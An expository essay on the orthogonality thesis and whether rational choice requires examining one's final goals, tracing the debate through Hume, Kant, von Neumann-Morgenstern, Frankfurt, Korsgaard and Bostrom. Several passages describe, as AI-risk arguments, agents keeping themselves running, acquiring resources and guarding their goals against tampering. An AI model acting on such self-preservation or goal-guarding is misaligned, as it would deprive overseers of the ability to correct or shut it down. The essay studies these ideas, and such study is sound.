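# The Orthogonality Thesis and Whether an Agent Can Act Rationally Without Examining Its Own Goals

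## The two claims and the terms they use

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and, with some caveats, gave it its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It is now a common premise in arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. "Orthogonal" means "at right angles". If intelligence is plotted on one axis of a graph and goals on the other, the thesis is that nearly every point represents an agent that could exist.

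The orthogonality thesis is often paired with a second claim, called the "no-reflection claim" here, that an agent can choose its actions rationally without asking whether its final goals are worth having. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems, presents the two together. It describes intelligence as accepting a goal and optimizing within it, and cites Bostrom's thesis to support the view that intelligence can work perfectly without ever questioning whether the goal is worth the effort.

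The orthogonality thesis, however, concerns what could exist, while the no-reflection claim concerns what choosing rationally requires. If full rationality required examining one's goals, a brilliant planner devoted to paperclips could still exist, consistent with the orthogonality thesis, but it would not be fully rational. If something in how minds learn made every mind above a certain level of ability kind, the orthogonality thesis would be false, but those minds might still keep choosing kind acts without ever asking whether kindness was worth having.

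People care about the thesis mostly for a practical reason. If intelligence brought good goals with it, builders would only need to make a machine capable, and it would need no further moral guidance. The philosopher Leonard Dung writes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that if superintelligence, meaning AI vastly superior to humans in intellect, necessarily had good goals, nobody would need to worry about harm from it. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky draws two lessons for policy. It is possible to build a nice AI, and it is possible to fail in the attempt, in which case the machine will not decide to be nice of its own accord. The thesis allows for good goals as much as bad ones. It doesn't imply that all goals are equally good, so someone who thinks paperclips are worthless can still accept it.

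The no-reflection claim affects whether we can still hope that a machine with a bad goal would notice that the goal is bad and drop it. If acting rationally involved asking whether one's goal was worth having, every rational machine would have to ask at some point. But a machine could plan superbly for years without ever asking if the no-reflection claim is true.

### Goals, utility and instrumental rationality

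A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström describes an instrumental goal as a "stepping stone". If a woman saves money to visit her sister, saving is an instrumental goal and her sister's company is very likely a final one. The same goal can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. Most people value their own survival for its own sake. Engineers could design a machine that placed no final value on survival, but Bostrom argues that it would often still have reason to keep itself running, because it could then do more to achieve its goal.

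Real goals are seldom clearly defined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that goals can be vague, and that some are never stated explicitly, so observers have to infer them from what an agent does. Formal work on rational choice leaves this problem aside and describes an agent's goals with a utility function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers.

The word "utility" can mislead here because Jeremy Bentham and the other classic utilitarians used it to mean pleasure or happiness. Decision theorists now usually use it to mean only preference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains. If a man would rather give his money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners, his utility function ranks the gift higher, whether or not giving makes him happy.

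Acts rarely have certain results, so an agent also needs a way to weigh outcomes by how likely they are. The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over all possible outcomes o, of the probability of the outcome if the agent does A, times its utility:

EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o)

The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. A utility function therefore has to represent both how the agent ranks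 outcomes and how large a risk of one outcome the agent will accept for a chance at another.

By "intelligence", Bostrom means instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to given ends. The orthogonality thesis is about intelligence in this sense. Philosophers also use "instrumental rationality" for a standard of conduct. According to Wallace and Kiesewetter's *Practical Reason* (2024), the most basic form of this standard is that agents should take the means necessary to their ends, and it assumes nothing about whether reason can scrutinize the ends themselves. A more ambitious version covers all of an agent's ends at once, and the rational act is then usually the one with the highest expected utility.

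This version assumes very little about the agent's goals. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adopts it as a substantive assumption about instrumental rationality and points out that it is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. The goals enter the formula through U, and the formula places no limit on what U may favour, though it does require consistent preferences. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person would drive in circles, wasting time and fuel without ending up better off by their own standards, and no utility function fits those preferences. The same criticism would apply to circular preferences among three charities or three crimes, so it has no bearing on whether any of the options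 is worth wanting.

The word "rationally" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) distinguishes whether an agent's attitudes and actions cohere from what the agent has reason to do. In its example, a madman's strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and he knows that pressing a certain button will start one. If he intends to press it, his attitudes cohere. But if reasons depend on what has value independently of anyone's desires, he presumably ought not to intend to press it. The no-reflection claim is hard to deny if "rationally" refers to coherence between ends and means. If it refers to what an agent has reason to do, the claim depends on whether there are reasons for having one final goal rather than another.

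### Three things called reflection

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon describe an agent with purely instrumental intelligence as one that can work out the means to whatever end it has been set, yet "would not reflect on that goal". This description is ambiguous because reflecting on a goal can mean at least three different activities.

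One way to examine goals is to choose and revise subgoals. Müller and Cannon give the example of a general who decides to withdraw and lose a battle in order to win the war. She thinks about her goal of winning the battle and gives it up, but that goal mattered to her as a step towards winning the war, which she never questions. Häggström regards working out which instrumental goals to pursue as a hallmark of intelligence, and Bostrom expects intelligent agents to change theirs routinely as they learn more. Nobody in the debate holds that a capable agent could do without revising its subgoals.

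An agent may also try to work out what its final goals are and how to protect them. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that AI systems able to improve themselves would be driven to clarify their goals and restate them as utility functions. In the talk, Omohundro said that programmers may leave a system's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm, and that a system about to rewrite its own code needs to know what the new code is supposed to achieve. If it plays both chess and checkers, it has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Once it has clarified its goals, it also has reason to protect them from tampering, since an agent that loves books might otherwise end up burning them.

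Bostrom suggests that people also often do not know precisely what their final goals are, and that they want their beliefs about them to improve. For example, a lawyer might realize after ten years that she never cared about the law, only about her father's approval. She has learned what her goal was, but she may never ask the separate question of whether his approval was worth ten years.

Evaluative reflection is asking whether one's final goals are worth having. The dispute over the no-reflection claim is only about this activity. A question worded as evaluative can easily turn into a question about means. Häggström imagines a machine whose goal is to maximize paperclips and which begins to wonder whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. To answer, it needs a criterion for "better". The criterion it has is paperclips, so it ends up asking which of the two goals would lead to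 more paperclips.

This kind of unsupported inference appears in many arguments. A common example is to infer from the fact that clever agents rethink their subgoals that they would rethink their final goals too. Müller and Cannon come close to this when they discuss a machine that realizes it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. They reason that such a machine can look beyond its immediate task, and that this seems to involve an ability to reflect on goals. Perhaps it does, but the example does not show this. The machine has found that staying in operation is a means to fetching coffee, and fetching coffee is as fixed a goal as before. Another unsupported inference runs in the opposite direction, from the premise that an agent would guard its final goals to the conclusion that rational choice has no place for judging them. A person can guard a goal fiercely without having any view about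 its worth, or after examining it carefully.

Two further distinctions help to keep the third activity separate. First, an agent's goals can change without any reflection, as when someone moves to a new city and, some years later, wants different things. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026), a classification of the ways in which systems alter themselves, treats a change in a system's standard of evaluation as its own category. The change counts as blind if no internal representation of the standard, or of what it does, helped to bring it about. The paper lists no uncontroversial current example of such a change, blind or otherwise, in artificial systems. Second, ability differs from motive. Dung grants that a superintelligence would probably be able to reconsider its goals, but argues that it might have no motive to change them. The no-reflection claim is compatible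 with that ability, because an agent may be able to reflect on its goals without needing to do so to act rationally.

### One choice, two agents

A small calculation illustrates the no-reflection claim. Two agents choose between the same two plans and agree on what each would bring about.

| | Paperclips made | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 with probability 0.9, otherwise none | 0 |
| Plan B | 60 for certain | 2 |

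The first agent, a paperclip counter, has the number of paperclips as its utility function. Plan A has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 and plan B has 60, so it picks A. The second agent, a life saver, has the number of lives saved as its utility function. Plan A now has an expected utility of 0 and plan B has 2, so it picks B.

Both agents use the same table and the same procedure. They multiply each utility by its probability, add up the results for each plan, and choose the plan with the larger total. They differ only in which column they score. The paperclip counter has the same information as the life saver, including the two lives in its predictions, but those lives add nothing to its total. Yudkowsky makes the general point that a paperclip maximizer needs answers only to factual questions, such as how many paperclips a given policy would produce and which policy would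 produce a great many. Neither agent judges its goal at any step, although most people would approve of what the life saver does.

More intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, would make the table more accurate. Suppose the paperclip counter investigates and learns that plan A works only half the time. Plan A's expected yield is now 50 paperclips, against 60 for plan B, so the counter switches to B. This saves two people, but the counter switches only because it expects ten more paperclips. Its behaviour has become much better without any change in its goal.

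The example can also include the other kinds of reflection. While carrying out plan A, the counter might find its usual wire sold out and buy from another supplier, which revises a subgoal. It might also notice that its goal is unclear, because nobody has settled whether bent paperclips count. If half of plan A's paperclips would come out bent, and the counter concludes that its goal never included bent ones, A falls to 0.9 × 50 = 45 and B is again the better plan. The counter has changed its decision by clarifying its goal, without asking whether paperclips are worth making.

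Simply giving the paperclip counter a second concern does not make it examine its goals either. If it values each life at w paperclips, plan A still scores 90 and plan B scores 60 + 2w, so the agent prefers B when w is greater than 15. This agent has more humane priorities than the original, but it has not examined them. It takes w as given, just as the first agent took the value of a paperclip as given. To ask whether 15 paperclips is the right value for a life, it would need a standard that is not part of the calculation.

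## Philosophers on whether reason can judge ends, 1739 to 1997

Philosophers usually trace the view that reason finds means but cannot judge ends to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. An older tradition, which Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise* follows back to Plato and the Stoics, held that reason and passion compete for control of a person and that reason should win. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that no such contest takes place. He wrote that reason alone never moves anyone to act and that it never opposes a passion. He used "passion" broadly, to cover desires, aversions and emotions, whether mild or violent.

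### Hume on what reason can do

Hume argues that reasoning only directs an impulse that comes from somewhere else. Some reasoning works out relations between ideas, as arithmetic does, and some discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum would settle the debt, so the arithmetic affects his conduct only through that wish. Knowledge of causes works in the same way. A man who expects pleasure from something wants it, and then wants whatever would bring it about. If he learns that something else would bring it about, he does that instead. But if he cares about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that they are connected does not move him.

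Hume infers that reason cannot restrain a passion either. Only an opposing impulse could do that, and if reason could supply one, it could also move the will by itself. This reasoning leads to his most famous sentence on the subject, "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Even if reason cannot stop a passion, it might still be able to find fault with it. Hume argues against this separately, from the nature of truth. A belief can be false because it represents something, but a passion represents nothing. When he is angry, Hume writes, his anger no more refers to any other object than his being thirsty or more than five foot high does. Since only something that represents the world can conflict with truth, no passion can be contrary to reason.

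Hume allows two loose senses in which a passion can be called unreasonable. It can rest on a false belief that something exists, or the person acting on it can choose means that will not work. In both cases, he says, the fault lies in the judgement. Someone who longs for a fruit because he believes it is delicious stops longing for it when he learns that it is not. Where there is no such mistake, "the understanding can neither justify nor condemn" the passion. On Hume's account, then, reason neither condemns extreme callousness nor supports extreme kindness. He concludes that a man does not act against reason if he would let the whole world be destroyed sooner than have his finger scratched, or if he accepts his own ruin to spare a complete stranger some slight discomfort.

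Hume also explains why people think they feel reason struggling with passion. Some passions, such as benevolence, love of life and kindness to children, are often so calm that people notice them only by their effects. Reasoning is calm too, so people mistake these passions for reason. When a man refuses a drink for the sake of his health, Hume would say that a calm desire has overcome a violent one, though the man may say that reason has overcome desire.

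The weak step in Hume's argument is the move from "passions are neither true nor false" to "reason cannot assess them". Intentions are not true or false either. Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that someone who intends to go shopping on Wednesday has no reason to drop the intention when she finds that she has not yet gone. Yet it seems incoherent to intend two things while believing that doing one rules out the other, a case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises against the idea that bad choice of means is the only practical incoherence. Fear is also a problem for Hume. Many people are afraid of a spider they know is harmless, although he says that passions yield without opposition as soon as we see that they rest on a mistake. Wallace and Kiesewetter count such fear as irrational. Hume's list of faults is therefore probably too short, but neither addition is a standard for judging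 final goals. Derek Parfit's later example of a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays is meant to supply one.

The Humean view says that rationality requires people to take the means to their ends and requires nothing more. Hume himself never states this requirement. He describes people who choose the wrong means because they misjudge causes, and he treats their error as a false belief. Wallace and Kiesewetter suggest that the historical Hume may have doubted practical reason in all its forms. The difference between Hume and the Humean view matters for the no-reflection claim. If Hume is right, no final goal is contrary to reason, but the further claim that pursuing the goal efficiently is rational depends on the Humean requirement.

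### Kant on ends that reason requires

Immanuel Kant held that reason can move people by itself and can determine what they should aim at. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he distinguished two kinds of command. A hypothetical imperative applies to someone because of an end he already has. Kant wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means within his power, so far as reason governs him. A categorical imperative applies whatever a person's ends are. In Kant's best-known version of it, people must act only on a policy they could at the same time will as a law for everyone.

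One of Kant's examples is a prosperous man who decides never to help anybody. Kant grants that a world in which everyone lived this way could exist, but argues that the man cannot consistently will it, because he will at some point need other people's help and would have willed that nobody give it. For Kant, the policy is therefore contrary to reason whether or not the man is fond of other people. Another version of the imperative tells people to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. A person who preferred the destruction of the world to a scratched finger might calculate perfectly, but he would be treating everyone else as worth less than his own comfort. In the later *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant says everyone has a duty to adopt two ends, their own perfection and the happiness of others.

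A Humean can reply that the prosperous man's need for help is a fact about what he wants. A hermit who would sincerely rather die than accept help could will a world where nobody helps anyone, without any conflict. Kant's defenders answer that nobody with limited powers can give up all interest in help, since anyone with ends wants the means to them. That is a good answer to the hermit, but it doesn't settle why he should care whether his policy could become a law for everyone, when his acting on it won't make it one. Kantians hold that this concern is part of being rational, while Humeans see the wish to live by rules that others could share as another calm passion that people mistake for reason, one that is admirable but that some people lack.

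### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave an exact form to the idea that rationality concerns only how an agent's preferences fit together. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), they showed under what conditions an agent's preferences can be represented by a utility function whose expected value the agent maximizes. They added a full proof in the second edition of 1947.

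The theorem concerns preferences among lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, and pL + (1 − p)N stands for a gamble that yields L with probability p and otherwise yields N. Textbooks now usually state four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
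- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.
- Independence: the agent prefers L to M exactly when it prefers pL + (1 − p)N to pM + (1 − p)N, for any lottery N and any p greater than 0 and no greater than 1.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function u that assigns each outcome a number, such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected value of u.

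To see how the numbers are found, suppose a diner prefers oysters to soup and soup to bread. Oysters get the number 1 and bread gets 0. By continuity, some gamble between oysters and bread is exactly as good to her as soup. If that gamble has a 0.7 chance of oysters, soup gets the number 0.7. Now suppose she must choose between an even chance of soup or bread and a 0.4 chance of oysters, with bread otherwise. By independence, we can replace the soup in the first option with the gamble she likes equally well, which gives her a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of oysters, with bread otherwise. She should therefore prefer the second option, which also has the higher expected utility, 0.4 compared with 0.35.

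The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If u represents her preferences, so does any function v = a × u + b in which a is positive, and no other function does. This is called a positive affine transformation, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Multiplying by 10 and adding 20 gives oysters 30, soup 27 and bread 20. This changes the zero point and the ratios between the numbers, so neither reflects her preferences. The step from bread to soup is still seven tenths of the step from bread to oysters. The numbers represent how she trades risks, but we can't use them alone to conclude that soup matters more to her than it does to somebody else.

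The utilities also don't measure what the outcomes are worth. In this construction, the 0.4 chance has a higher utility because the diner prefers it, not the other way around.

None of the axioms mentions a particular outcome, such as eating oysters, so they don't require an agent to prefer one outcome to another. If we take preferences that satisfy all four axioms and swap "oysters" with "bread" throughout, the new preferences satisfy them too. If we reverse the diner's whole ranking, so that she likes best whatever she used to like least, her utility function becomes −u and she still satisfies the axioms. An agent who would rather see the world destroyed than scratch a finger can therefore satisfy every axiom, and so can an agent with the opposite preference.

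The theorem shows that these four axioms rule out no final goal. It does not prove Hume right, because it leaves open whether reason includes further principles that rule some goals out, and Kant could therefore have accepted it in full.

Even judging whether someone's preferences are consistent requires a view about which outcomes count as different. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, imagines a spa where each room costs a dollar to enter. Arnold pays to sit in the Jacuzzi, then pays for the sauna, the swimming pool, and the Jacuzzi again. Judged only by his movements, he seems to have circular preferences and to have spent money to end up where he began, but he has had a pleasant evening. The traveller who drives in circles between three cities would look equally sensible if he enjoyed the drive. Hubin argues that to call either of them inconsistent,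 we have to assume something about what they prefer that their behaviour alone does not reveal. Humeans answer the worry that this brings back value judgements by saying that the agent's own concerns determine which differences matter, so nobody else has to judge whether those concerns are good.

Other critics dispute the requirement to maximize. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe people who settle for a good enough outcome, stick to their earlier plans unless something goes wrong, or give extra weight to avoiding the worst results. These people do not seem irrational. If these critics are right, rational agents have more freedom in how they pursue their ends, but it would not follow that reason selects the ends.

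### Frankfurt's wanton

An agent that satisfies the axioms ranks outcomes but need not have an opinion about its ranking. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described something close to a human version of such an agent. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he asked what distinguishes persons from other creatures that have desires and make choices. He answered that persons care about which of their desires move them to act.

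A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about desires. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better, but doesn't want to act on it. Usually, though, people who want to have a desire also want it to govern what they do. For example, a man may want his desire to concentrate on his work to determine how he acts. Frankfurt calls this kind of second-order desire a "second-order volition", and he calls a creature with desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton". Animals that have desires and very young children are wantons, and he thinks some adults may be too, or may sometimes act wantonly.

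His main illustration compares two drug addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he takes the drug, he feels defeated by a force that is not really his own. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, but he does not care which is stronger.

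Frankfurt says that a wanton may have rational faculties of a high order and may deliberate about how to get what he wants. The wanton addict might compare dealers, save money and keep a reserve for days when supplies run out. He might do all this better than the unwilling addict, whose efforts to resist get in the way. But he never considers whether his desires are desirable. Frankfurt says the wanton lacks personhood and freedom of the will, but does not call him irrational for failing to examine his desires. He holds that the essence of being a person "lies not in reason but in will". A person still needs reason, because only a rational creature can become critically aware of its own desires, but having reason does not oblige anyone to use it that way.

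The wanton is the closest human model of the no-reflection claim, though not an exact one. A wanton follows whichever inclination is strongest, and if his inclinations change from hour to hour, his choices may well be inconsistent. To satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, he would also need stable preferences. People who are not wantons may also never ask whether their final goals are worth having. Frankfurt notes that a second-order volition need not express a moral view and that people may form one without serious thought. Somebody could want to be free of his love of opera because his friends laugh at it.

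Gary Watson raised a related difficulty in *Free Agency* (1975). Second-order volitions are desires too, so he asked why they should represent what a person wants with more authority than the desires they are about. If they need approval from a third level of desire, that level needs approval from a fourth, and so on without end. Frankfurt had foreseen this regress and held that a decisive commitment stops it. A man who wholeheartedly wants to be moved by his desire to work can say that no further question arises about whether he wants to want this. Watson thought such a commitment would be arbitrary unless it reflected what the person judged to be worth doing, and he made this kind of judgement central to free action instead of higher-order desire. A Humean can accept the objection but draw the opposite conclusion. If attitudes towards desires are only more desires, someone who reflects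 on his motives is still consulting his passions, including some about other passions.

### Vague ends

The wanton addict knows exactly what he wants, so his deliberation looks like a search for means. Ordinary ends are often much vaguer. Three philosophers argued that reasoning about such ends must involve more than finding means, because a person cannot look for the means to an end without knowing what would count as achieving it.

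Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what contributes to our ends. Aurel Kolnai argued in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962) that finding out what causes what is a factual inquiry, so the distinctively practical work lies in deciding what to pursue. David Wiggins read Aristotle more sympathetically in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1976). Something can contribute to an end by being part of it as well as by causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of playing one measure of a sonata, which contributes to a performance of the sonata by being part of it. On Wiggins's account, someone with a vague end first searches for the best specification of it, and can consider means only after she has found one.

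Suppose a woman has ten days off work and wants to have a good holiday. She can't book anything yet, because a beach, a walking tour and ten days in bed would all be holidays, and each requires different arrangements. She remembers that last summer she lay on a beach and was bored by the third day, and that the best part of the year was a long conversation with her brother on a train. She decides that a good holiday, for her and this year, would be walking in the hills with him. Railway timetables and waterproof boots become relevant only after she has decided this. Her decision settles what the holiday would consist of, rather than identifying something that causes good holidays in the way that boots cause dry feet.

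Her preferences were incomplete under the axioms because she had no settled ranking of beach, hills and bed, so she had no utility function to maximize. The theorem applies to her only after she has decided. She can't use it to decide, since any complete and consistent ranking would satisfy the axioms.

Richardson argues in *Practical reasoning about final ends* that people can determine even their final ends rationally, by specifying them in light of one another and revising them so that they form a coherent whole. On this account, the woman can decide well or badly. She may also want to spend less money and see more of her family. The walking holiday fits all three ends, whereas staying alone in an expensive hotel would serve none of them well. If she said that a good holiday meant ten days of answering office email, a friend could reasonably tell her that she had misunderstood what she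 was looking for.

Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) offers Humeans a reply based on a broad account of deliberation. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation connects it to motivations she already has. Besides finding causal means, such deliberation can include working out what would make an evening entertaining for someone who wants entertainment. On this view the woman was working out what would satisfy her existing desires. Her boredom on the beach was evidence about her tastes, and her affection for her brother was a further desire that favoured one option over another. She used reason to interpret and combine her motivations, and it supplied no standard from outside them. The friend's protest about office email appeals to what the word "holiday" means and to what the woman is known to enjoy, and a Humean can accept both.

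The reply works for this example but becomes less convincing as ends become more abstract. Someone who wants to "live well" has an end with almost no content, so nearly everything that matters depends on how he specifies it. Because "well" is an evaluative word, he cannot specify the end without asking what is worth doing, and clarifying his goal becomes hard to distinguish from evaluating it. Someone who wants to own every stamp issued in 1910 may have to decide whether damaged stamps count, but after that he only has to find and buy them. Wiggins and Richardson have therefore identified a limit on the no-reflection claim. An agent whose goals are vague or contain evaluative terms may have to reflect on what is worthwhile before it can choose at all, while an agent with a precise goal can avoid the question.

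### Korsgaard on the commitment behind means

Most philosophers have assumed that a rational person whose end is perfectly clear will take the means to it, and have argued only about whether reason requires anything else. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Christine Korsgaard (1997) asked what makes this requirement binding. She concluded that reason can require people to take the means to their ends only if it also requires them to have certain ends.

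Korsgaard argues against the Humean view from the premise that a rule can guide people only if they could break it. She reads Hume as identifying a person's end with what he wants most, and as judging what he wants most by what he actually does. If a patient needs an injection to stay healthy and refuses it because he hates needles, this view implies that he most wanted to avoid needles. It follows that neither he nor anyone else has ever failed to take the means to his end. To allow for failure, the Humean has to separate a person's ends from whatever he happens to pursue. Korsgaard considers two ways to do this. The Humean could say that a person's ends are the things he has reason to want, which brings in rational standards for ends. Or the Humean could say that they are the things he "really" wants, but then there must be a requirement to follow real desires when other desires tempt him,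 and that requirement is not about means.

Hubin thinks the charge of triviality is easy to answer. He describes Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She keeps the peace because she expects harmony to eventually make her mother less domineering. In fact, only standing up to her mother would work. The Humean can therefore tell Amelia that her ends give her reason to do something different both from what she does and from what she is trying to do. Hubin adds that the Humean can even criticize a final end in one way. If a healthy relationship is unattainable, and wanting it makes Amelia waste effort she needs for her other ends, she has instrumental reason to stop wanting it, whether or not it was worth wanting.

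Hubin finds a more serious worry behind the charge of triviality, one that the philosopher Warren Quinn shared. An end is supposed to give us a reason to take the means to it, but it is unclear how it can do so if there is no reason for the end itself. Quinn imagined a man who is simply disposed to turn on any radio he sees switched off. This disposition seems to give him no reason to turn on radios. Hubin agrees, but says that valuing something involves more than a disposition to bring it about. He admits that adding feelings of pleasure and regret may not remove the worry.

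Hubin's solution borrows from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A parking regulation is valid law because a council made it under powers granted by a statute, and the statute is valid because Parliament passed it. The basic rule that Parliament's enactments are law is neither valid nor invalid. Officials accept it and use it to test the validity of all other laws, just as the standard metre bar in Paris once set the length of a metre without itself being a correct or incorrect metre. Hubin treats final ends the same way, as brute facts about a person that are neither rationally advisable nor inadvisable in themselves. For an action to be rationally advisable is for it to bear the right relation to those ends.

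This answer is consistent, but it gives the judgements it defends less authority. Hubin acknowledges that he would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons they have in this sense. Calling an act rationally advisable then means only that it fits the agent's ends, which leaves open whether the agent should perform it. Hubin's view therefore supports a modest form of the no-reflection claim, that an agent can choose well by its own standards without examining them. Others may still have good grounds to wish it had chosen differently.

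Opponents of the Humean view sometimes argue that accepting even the requirement to take the means to one's ends undermines it, because that requirement seems to bind people whether or not they want to comply. *Against All Reason?* summarizes the argument: once we accept one rational norm that does not depend on desire, there seems to be no principled ground for refusing others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Dreier replies that the instrumental norm has a special status. If someone has an end and knows the necessary means but is not moved to take it, giving him the further end of being instrumentally rational would not help, because he would fail to take the means to that end too. Without the disposition to take the means to one's ends, nobody could respond to practical reasons at all, so Dreier concludes that ultimate reasons are instrumental. The encyclopedia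 objects that this does not follow, because we may need a capacity in order to respond to reasons without that capacity determining which reasons there are.

Philosophers can also explain the requirement without assuming that the end is good. If having an end always gave a person reason to take the means, people could create reasons for terrible acts by adopting terrible ends. But if the requirement applied only to worthwhile ends, a burglar who wanted to open a safe but didn't bother to bring his tools would escape criticism. Many philosophers therefore read it as a requirement on the combination of end and means, as Wallace and Kiesewetter explain. The burglar must either bring the tools or give up the burglary. Either would make him coherent, and the requirement gives him no reason to burgle.

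Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, agrees with Korsgaard that choosing is more than having desires, but he separates choosing an end from endorsing it. People sometimes choose what they believe they should not, and they can be clever in pursuing it. Wallace locates the incoherence of failing to intend the necessary means in the person's beliefs. Suppose a man intends to catch the early ferry and believes that he cannot catch it unless he intends to set an alarm, but does not intend to set one. If he knows this about himself, he is committed to believing that he cannot catch the ferry. But on Wallace's account, intending to catch it involves believing that he can, so his beliefs contradict each other whether or not the trip is worthwhile. Critics reply that he may not have noticed that he has formed no intention about the alarm. The account then needs a further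 requirement that he be aware of what he does and does not intend, and it is debatable whether rationality demands this.

Korsgaard attributes the requirement to autonomy, the agent's capacity to govern itself. She argues that to will an end, as opposed to merely wanting it, is to commit oneself to bringing it about, and that this commitment needs principles that direct people to adopt some ends over others. Without them, according to *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, the instrumental principle "cannot stand alone". A Humean can accept that willing differs from wanting but deny that the commitment needs such principles.

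Even if Korsgaard is right, a person can be committed to an end without having examined it. A farmer's son who takes over the family farm may regard keeping it going as obviously worthwhile, and plan for decades on that basis, without ever asking whether it is. His commitment is normative, and he acquired it by growing up on the farm. Korsgaard's view implies that if he did ask, there would be standards for a good answer, and that his reasons for mending the fences ultimately depend on those standards. The no-reflection claim could still correctly describe how he chooses from day to day without explaining what gives him good reason to choose that way.

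## Bostrom's thesis of 2012 and what follows from it

The philosophers from Hume to Korsgaard were arguing about people, but in *The Superintelligent Will* Bostrom asked how intelligence relates to motives in any kind of mind, including machines not yet built. In the first part, he defends the orthogonality thesis. In the rest, he argues that agents with very different final goals would often pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

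### Why a machine need not want what people want

Bostrom begins with the space of all possible minds, in which human minds would form a small, tight cluster. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, but their brains had the same layers and the same types of neuron. People judge differences between minds by the differences they see among humans, and they readily ascribe human motives to things that have none, as when a driver complains that the car doesn't want to start. Bostrom takes another example from Yudkowsky, who described old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably assumed, without thinking about it, that a giant insect would find a woman attractive.

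An artificial mind could be stranger than an alien that had evolved. The alien would probably care about food, injury and its young, and if it belonged to a social species, it might resent free-riders or worry about its reputation. A machine need not care about any of this. Bostrom's examples of possible final goals are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible. He adds that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like these than one with human-like values.

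This removes one reason for expecting a machine to have human motives, but it doesn't show which motives to expect. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the shared origin of all the intelligent minds we know could support either of two conclusions. Minds with a different origin might have different motives. Or perhaps only evolution or a close imitation of it can produce high intelligence, in which case similar motives would come with it. The essay also points out that Bostrom's remark about simple goals is itself a claim that some goals are more likely than others.

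### The thesis and its caveats

Bostrom then states the thesis, describing an agent's intelligence and its final goals as "orthogonal axes" on which agents could differ without restriction. His next sentence qualifies this by putting "more or less" before both the level of intelligence and the final goal. John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012) explains that "orthogonal" here has the meaning used in statistics and computer science, where it describes properties that can vary independently.

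The hedges cover three kinds of exception. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have complex motives because they would take too much memory. A thermostat, for example, can't aim at a fair tax system. A system may also need to integrate a goal into its decision-making before we can say it has the goal. If a programmer saved the words "promote world peace" in a file that a chess program never opened, the program would not be pursuing world peace. Making those words guide its choices would take processing power and perhaps some intelligence. Finally, an intelligent mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

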